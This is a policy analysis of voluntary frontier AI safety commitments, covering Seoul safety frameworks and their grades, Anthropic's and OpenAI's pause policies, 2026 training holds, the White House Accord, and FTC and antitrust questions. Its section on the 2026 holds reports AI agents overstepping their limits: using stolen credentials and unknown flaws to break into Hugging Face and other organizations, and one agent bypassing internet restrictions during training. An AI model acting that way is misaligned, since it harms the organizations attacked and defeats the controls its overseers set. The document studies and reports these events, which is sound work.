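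### Who published a framework after Seoul

METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in frontier models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit, and the first company published one that September. A year later, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that four companies had published frameworks and another thirteen had promised at Seoul to do so.

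At most ten of the original sixteen signatories met the February 2025 deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. A version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from before August 2025 lists only these ten and Magic, and xAI had published only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil some part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

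Nvidia later published a framework and xAI completed its draft, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not published one. Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing either. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

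The Seoul pledge had wider participation than the White House one, but the Chinese companies that signed it produced no frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, did not sign. According to a Carnegie Endowment article that METR lists, Chinese companies including DeepSeek have made a separate set of safety commitments similar to those from Seoul.

### What the frameworks contain

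*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) graded all twelve frameworks. It scored each one from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them (including setting a limit on acceptable risk), treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results.

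The table shows these grades next to the White House scores. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the company did not sign the White House commitments.

| Developer | White House score | Framework overall | Governance | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80 | 34 | 49 | 26 | 21 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| G42 | – | 24 | 38 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
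| Meta | 67 | 21 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 77 | 20 | 12 | 22 | 21 | 27 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 | 25 | 7 | 13 | 28 |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 | 21 | 11 | 16 | 23 |
| xAI | – | 16 | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | – | 11 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Naver | – | 10 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious and covers much that the Seoul commitments did not require, such as a chief risk officer, so the median overall grade of 18 percent does not measure how many of their Seoul promises companies kept. It is fairer to compare that grade with the 54 percent a company would score if it copied the industry's best existing provision on every criterion. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. AI companies would not have to invent governance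 measures such as risk committees and internal auditors, which banks and nuclear operators have long had.

The grades cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, which helped write the third-ranked framework, G42's. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had graded.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is closer to a test of the Seoul promise itself. It records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. All twelve include safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine have capability thresholds; those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not, though the Seoul text also allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways. Nine include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development.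 Only six of the twenty signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had written down both, which together make up the most demanding part of what they promised.

Even where such conditions exist, they are often loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave the company discretion over whether to pause. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, because companies used words such as "severe" without explaining how to tell when they applied. Outsiders would often have trouble determining whether a company had exceeded its own limits.

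### Cheap promises and costly ones

Companies mostly kept the promises that required little of them or that they had other reasons to keep. Describing a model's capabilities helps sell it, and joining a consortium takes little effort. Publishing a framework takes more staff time and exposes a company to criticism, but it does not delay a product.

Cost and effort do not fully explain which promises companies kept. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap for a large company, which also has good reason to advertise the reward, yet eight of the sixteen White House signatories scored zero on this commitment. A few companies also kept some promises that took more effort. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing, and they were the only two whose red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the White House text. But both were early adopters of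 safety frameworks, so they may have wanted to do this work anyway.

Companies could lose the most by keeping their promise not to release a dangerous model, and the closest thing to a test of that promise is discouraging. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that the company's model Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, dropped the thresholds and a commitment to let outsiders test the company's safeguards, and it replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Since the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI could argue that it had never bound itself to them. It had less excuse for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, after promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

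Google DeepMind's framework also became vaguer. One version defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research partly as a doubling of the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024. The next referred only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, though they add that a company may simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice. The missing explanation is still a problem, because the Seoul text obliged companies to publish their reasons when their approach changed. Explaining would not have been hard. In 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length.

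Several frameworks also let a company relax its precautions if its rivals are less careful. Google DeepMind's newer version allows it to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' existing products. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already reached the same capability.

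These are conditional commitments, like the pledges in Han and colleagues' model, but they lack the sanction that made those pledges work. The rival whose conduct frees a company from its promise may also have signed nothing. If a developer outside the pledge released a model carelessly, signatories could therefore loosen their safeguards and still comply with their own frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends such clauses by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage, the same coordination problem the pledges were meant to solve.

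### A format for later laws

The pledges may have been useful even if they changed little at the time, because they gave companies a common format that legislators could later make compulsory. Some supporters hoped for this from the start. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the Seoul announcement that the commitments would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

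The documents support much of this argument. Under the Seoul text, companies publish a framework, set thresholds, explain their safeguards and assign responsibility for them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, and those that do are expected to define tiers of risk based on what a model can do. METR prints both texts beside extracts from the companies' frameworks, which they clearly resemble.

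The laws resemble the pledge, but legislators could have taken the format directly from METR or from the frameworks that already existed in 2023. The strongest argument for the Seoul commitments is that they spread the format. Without them, legislators might have had four examples instead of twelve, and companies could more easily have called the requirement untried. But nobody knows how many of the other eight companies would have published frameworks anyway.

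The laws are also stricter where the pledge was weakest. A developer covered by SB 53 must publish its own framework and comply with it, and faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The European code requires signatories to use measurable tiers and give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

California kept one weakness of the format by letting each developer choose its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. If a framework says that a company "may" pause, a company that continues has not violated it. The prospect of a fine could even encourage vaguer frameworks, since a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

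## Companies' own promises to pause or delay

Anthropic published the first safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards were not ready. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights.

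This promise did not depend on what rivals did. In a footnote meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said it would not use other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols. In the two-firm example, this amounts to accepting the payoff of 1 for being careful while the other firm rushes.

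Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite its safety policy. Its 2023 promise to define level 4 before training a level-3 model had lapsed by May 2025. When the company released Claude Opus 4 with level-3 protections, it had published general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning signs promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its website but had not flagged it in the main list of revisions.

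### A pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic dropped the promise to stop when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the reason: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

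The new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic has to publish risk reports, which outside reviewers are meant to examine, and a roadmap of safety goals. The company says these goals are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is conditional. It will follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If it is well ahead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*. Without a significant lead it would no longer pause, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

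This promise resembles the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in the model the follower also holds back, because the leader would race if it didn't. Anthropic's rivals have not promised to hold back. The condition may also rarely apply for long, since Amodei says the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart.

An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It says readers wrongly took the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and blames Anthropic for giving that impression. This is a fair answer to a charge of breach of contract, but it does not help with coordination, because a rival has little reason to rely on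 a promise that the company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew this one early. Its July text says that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others race on, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The revised version allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

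Outsiders can watch for the required announcement, unlike Anthropic's judgment about the size of its lead. But keeping safeguards stronger than a rival's is a weak limit if the rival has hardly any. By early 2026, both companies had accepted that a competitor's carelessness could change their obligations to the public.

### Six holds in 2026

Later that year both companies held back anyway, at first because of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organizations. Its staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

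OpenAI responded by suspending some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models, Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and extended the pause to its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By the end of the month, it had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

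Anthropic later took two measures that did not follow an accident. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also said it would wait two weeks before using each new model that "advances the frontier" to help make later models more capable.

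| Hold | Length | What stopped | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning aimed at releasing its latest models | OpenAI's statements |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Riskier reinforcement learning and certain cybersecurity tests | Anthropic's statements, including its share prospectus |
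| OpenAI, September | Until OpenAI is confident in added safeguards | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI's statements |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | October release dropped | Public release | Whether customers can get the model |
| Anthropic, next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The start of pretraining | The prospectus, which confirms a delay but not the dates |
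| Anthropic, waiting period | 14 days for each such model | Research to make later models more capable; alignment, security and safety work are exempt | No published log |

A company that wants credit for caution can easily prove that it has held back a release, because outsiders can see whether a product is on sale. They cannot see whether a training run has stopped. Yet holding back training may matter more, since the accidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models.

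Some of the six holds cost the companies more than others. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after its August pause, but dropping GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model on the market and would stay ahead at least until OpenAI's next releases. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back a model that went beyond its instructions, because such a model could harm the customers who used it.

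Other developers kept releasing models. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Two days later xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026). Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, initially available only to a restricted group, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

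Google and Meta had suffered similar accidents. In September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reported. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a testing firm's configuration error left it connected to the internet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), but he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

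### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). Asianet Newsable reported that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the company is not satisfied in January, it will wait longer.

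Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings give this some support. Its researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks brings as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the equivalent is 8 to 18 weeks.

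But that calculation overstates the loss, because Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model. The critical blog Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A late start to pretraining affects products that customers would not have seen for months. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

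The two-week waiting period burdens Anthropic even less, because it applies only to research on making models more capable, and Anthropic decides which research that is. During those two weeks, the company could still use a new model for security or alignment work whose results also help build the model's successor. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as his company has committed to on its own.

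### The delay in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The disclosure appeared in the prospectus it made public on 26 October, before selling shares for the first time, among the risk factors, which list what could go wrong with the business. Anthropic also warned there that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

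This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. Some news reports described it as a pause of more than a month in training. If the original start date was in November, however, Anthropic had decided to start later but had not yet waited when it filed the prospectus.

Because the statement is in a prospectus, Anthropic would take a legal risk by making it up. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly issued shares can sue the company over a false statement that matters to investors, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, though it is otherwise scathing about the delay.

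The law protects investors' money, though, and damages depend on a fall in the share price. An investor who lost money because Anthropic had hidden a delay would have a stronger claim than one who complained that the company had been less cautious than it said. No one could use the prospectus to make Anthropic wait until January. The prospectus provides some evidence that the company decided to wait, but none about whether the security work was good enough to end the wait.

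Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published his essay, but the rise cannot show how much investors value caution. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy. Attentive investors had also known about the delay since October.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks careful companies can gain from their caution. In what he calls the "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

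In the two-firm example, the recruits act as a subsidy to the careful firm, without a government having to pay for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the recruits would have to be worth more than 3 to make care the best choice. Amodei gives no figures, and his evidence is his own experience of hiring. Other companies did adopt policies like Anthropic's 2023 policy, but METR had also proposed that kind of framework, and the Seoul pledge later required one.

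thezvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rejected company about why it lost them. He also objects that the scheme requires Anthropic to stay near the front. Amodei concedes much of this. The race to the top works best for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

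Recruits can also reward only the precautions they know about. They might notice a published framework or a cancelled product, but would not know about a postponed training run unless the company told them. The scheme therefore favors precautions that companies can advertise, and may do little to encourage burdensome internal ones, such as keeping a new model away from research for two weeks.

### Can one company's pause persuade its rivals?

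The blog Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic itself decides when it has done enough. The blog had dismissed an earlier Anthropic offer, to slow down if every rival did too, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The new delay does not depend on rivals, but they still cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping to it, so they have no more reason to hold back than before.

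An expensive act can be informative when a promise is not. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* discusses an invented scenario in which Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value every day while it holds back a dangerous model. Few people would think a company was taking such losses for publicity.

The reply works in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both firms expect the other to rush, so each gets 3. In the stag hunt, an honest firm, which means to be careful, gains 3 if it persuades its rival to be careful too, because joint care brings 6. A bluffer, which means to keep rushing, gains only 2, because rushing against a careful rival brings 5. A first step that lowers a firm's payoff by between 2 and 3 is therefore worth taking for the honest firm but not for the bluffer, so a rival that sees the step can infer that the firm means to be careful. In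 the prisoner's dilemma, the honest firm still gains 3 but the bluffer gains 6, so any step that would deter the bluffer would also deter the honest firm.

It is doubtful whether Anthropic's delay was a big enough sacrifice to count as such a step. Better protection against theft benefits the company anyway, since the weights are among its most valuable property, so a bluffing company might have spent the same six weeks in the same way. The months without Mythos are better evidence, because Anthropic gave up part of a lead that its rivals could see.

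OpenAI's delayed share listing is also hard to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that AI safety was the reason the company would not go public in 2026, and called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). But other companies were postponing their listings at the time because of volatile markets, and Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic.

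OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own either. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, it published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every other leading developer to commit to the same. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. OpenAI had paused earlier, in August and September, after accidents with its own models.

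### Evaluators inside the companies

A rival or government would have more reason to believe that a company had paused if an independent person inside the company could confirm it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to employees'. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI soon did the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

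The access has fallen short of the promise. thezvi calls the commitment excellent but finds that it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to hide even if they have nothing else to hide. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up they found to Anthropic's own use of AI, which rivals and the public could not have learned from outside. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The visit also began a month before Amodei's proposal, so the pledge cannot fully explain it.

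METR's estimate matters for a threshold in the July version of Anthropic's own policy, which covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. METR reported something close to this, but it compared progress with a year earlier and looked only at well-specified tasks. The two measures could easily differ, and under the policy Anthropic decides whether its models have reached the threshold.

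Evaluators could check a 14-day wait much more easily, by looking at which research jobs used the new model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety research ends and capability research begins. Tech Trenches objects that he neither names anyone who will do this for Anthropic's own waiting period nor promises to publish a record.

### Stopping together

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a leading developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. They then analyze the danger and put precautions in place, and nobody resumes until the work meets agreed safety thresholds. The mildest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the holds of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused, fixed what they thought was wrong and decided for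 themselves when to restart, and no rival was required to pause with them.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were asking for help with this missing part. There had been 1,224 signatories by the count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders. They wanted tools for a later slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

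Critics accused the signatories of virtue signaling and of seeking rules that would favor established companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Two companies did stop some of their work within weeks, but neither could make Google, Meta or xAI do the same, which partly answers the objection that the companies could simply stop by themselves. Anthropic made a similar point to investors in its October prospectus. As thezvi reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise limit its pace only together with the industry, and its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

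## The 2026 White House Accord and the antitrust limits on agreements between rivals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about the safety of frontier models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Accord was more of a joint undertaking than the separate pauses of that summer, but it did not commit anyone to slow down.

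Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments. xAI, which had not signed the first White House pledge, signed the Accord. All six signatories are American.

### Four layers of control

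The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking other systems, which several signatories' models had done that year. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

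The last two layers go beyond the 2023 commitments and address the weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' safety frameworks. A board committee that receives an auditor's report cannot easily claim later that it did not know about a problem.

But the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company planned to review its models' activity once a week, an auditor could truthfully report that the reviews were operating as intended, even if a model could do serious damage in an afternoon. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The accord also sets no deadline or penalty, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

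Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the text does not support turning the promises into law immediately and says only that this may make sense over time. In June, the administration had ordered another voluntary scheme, under which the government could examine frontier models before release.

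It is hard to judge the Accord's effect from the signatories' conduct since September. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators before they signed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the debate. Anthropic paused further general releases of frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Neither Google nor Anthropic broke the Accord, because it does not limit what companies release or how fast.

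### How the FTC could enforce a promise

The main legal route to enforcement is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and competition. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an independent audit and then quietly drops it may be deceiving its customers. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* sets out the FTC's 1983 test for deception. The agency must identify a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that is material, which generally means likely to affect what the consumer does.

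The FTC would have a fairly strong case against a signatory that lacked the auditor it had promised. The Accord says companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", so a signatory could hardly claim that its promises were not meant for customers. A claim that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much weaker, because reasonable people disagree about what the word requires. The FTC would also have to show that customers care about the promise when they choose a product. Once a company openly withdraws its promise, it is not deceiving anyone by failing to keep it, even if its models become more dangerous.

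The usual remedy is an order to stop the deception. A company could often comply by no longer claiming to have an auditor, without hiring one. According to the FTC's summary of its powers, the agency can seek civil penalties only "in some instances". One is the violation of an earlier order, so a first offence usually brings no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court also made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money, by ruling that it could not use its quickest route to court to do so.

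Facebook's case shows that the process can be slow but can eventually lead to a large fine. A 2012 order settled charges that the company had broken its privacy promises. It imposed no fine but required outside privacy audits for 20 years. Seven years later, in 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. That is a long delay in frontier AI. Under the same process, a firm in the two-firm example would face a fine only if it rushed again after the first round.

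The FTC has some advantage in finding out what companies do because it can order them to submit special reports, and a company that ignores an order can eventually owe a penalty for each day of delay (FTC, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law.

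The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That article and Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* both find that the FTC now does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. A case over a broken safety promise would be closer to the false-claims cases.

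The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed the original Rytr order. By October 2026 the agency said companies are responsible for what their AI agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. But Ferguson is also one of four officials leading Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which aims in part to keep the United States ahead in AI. He would therefore have to decide whether to bring cases against companies whose success he is supposed to promote.

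### Why a pact to slow down resembles a cartel

The Accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but they could not safely use those meetings to agree on a slower pace of development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, including price-fixing and limits on output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and in the worst cases executives can go to prison.

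The two-firm table shows why a court would be suspicious. Joint care raises each firm's profit from 3 to 6, but each firm is tempted to cheat and earn 9. A price-fixing cartel has the same structure. The AI companies would say the extra profit comes from avoiding disasters, while their customers might say it comes from spending less on improving products, and both could be right.

AI companies that agreed to slow down would have trouble defending their agreement on the grounds that competition was too dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public in that trade, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies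 could still argue that their agreement improved competition in some way.

Antitrust law also covers agreements on the pace of research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a court order against such conduct. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying a technology that endangers the public rather than one that protects it, but they would still be rivals agreeing on how fast to innovate.

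A safety standard is easier to defend because it limits how a company makes its product without limiting how much it sells or when. Suppose rivals adopt a common test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A company that passes in a week can release its model in a week, and its rivals still have reason to pass sooner. If they agree instead that nobody will begin a large training run before July, even a company with excellent safeguards has to wait. Many proposals fall in between. For example, a rule against using a new model for AI research for 60 days after its training gives people time to study the model, but it also restricts the research by which the companies compete.

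Companies can still violate antitrust law when they set standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the association's role did not protect them from antitrust liability. AI developers could misuse a standard in the same way, for example by writing a security test that only companies with their own data centres could pass.

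Antitrust law is strictest about enforcement, the part of a pact that would make it work. In Han and colleagues' models, pledges need someone to punish those who break them, for instance by refusing to collaborate with them. An agreement among several companies to refuse business with a rival is called a group boycott, and it can be illegal in itself. The companies could perhaps agree on a safety test with little legal risk, but jointly cutting off a company that failed to run it would be much riskier.

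### The subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, and they say these subscribers will get less for their money if the companies have agreed to improve their models more slowly.

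The complaint traces the alleged agreement to the employees' open letter of July. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object when companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also presents the case as a defence of safety, arguing that AI could escape human control if profit-making companies settle safety matters through private agreements.

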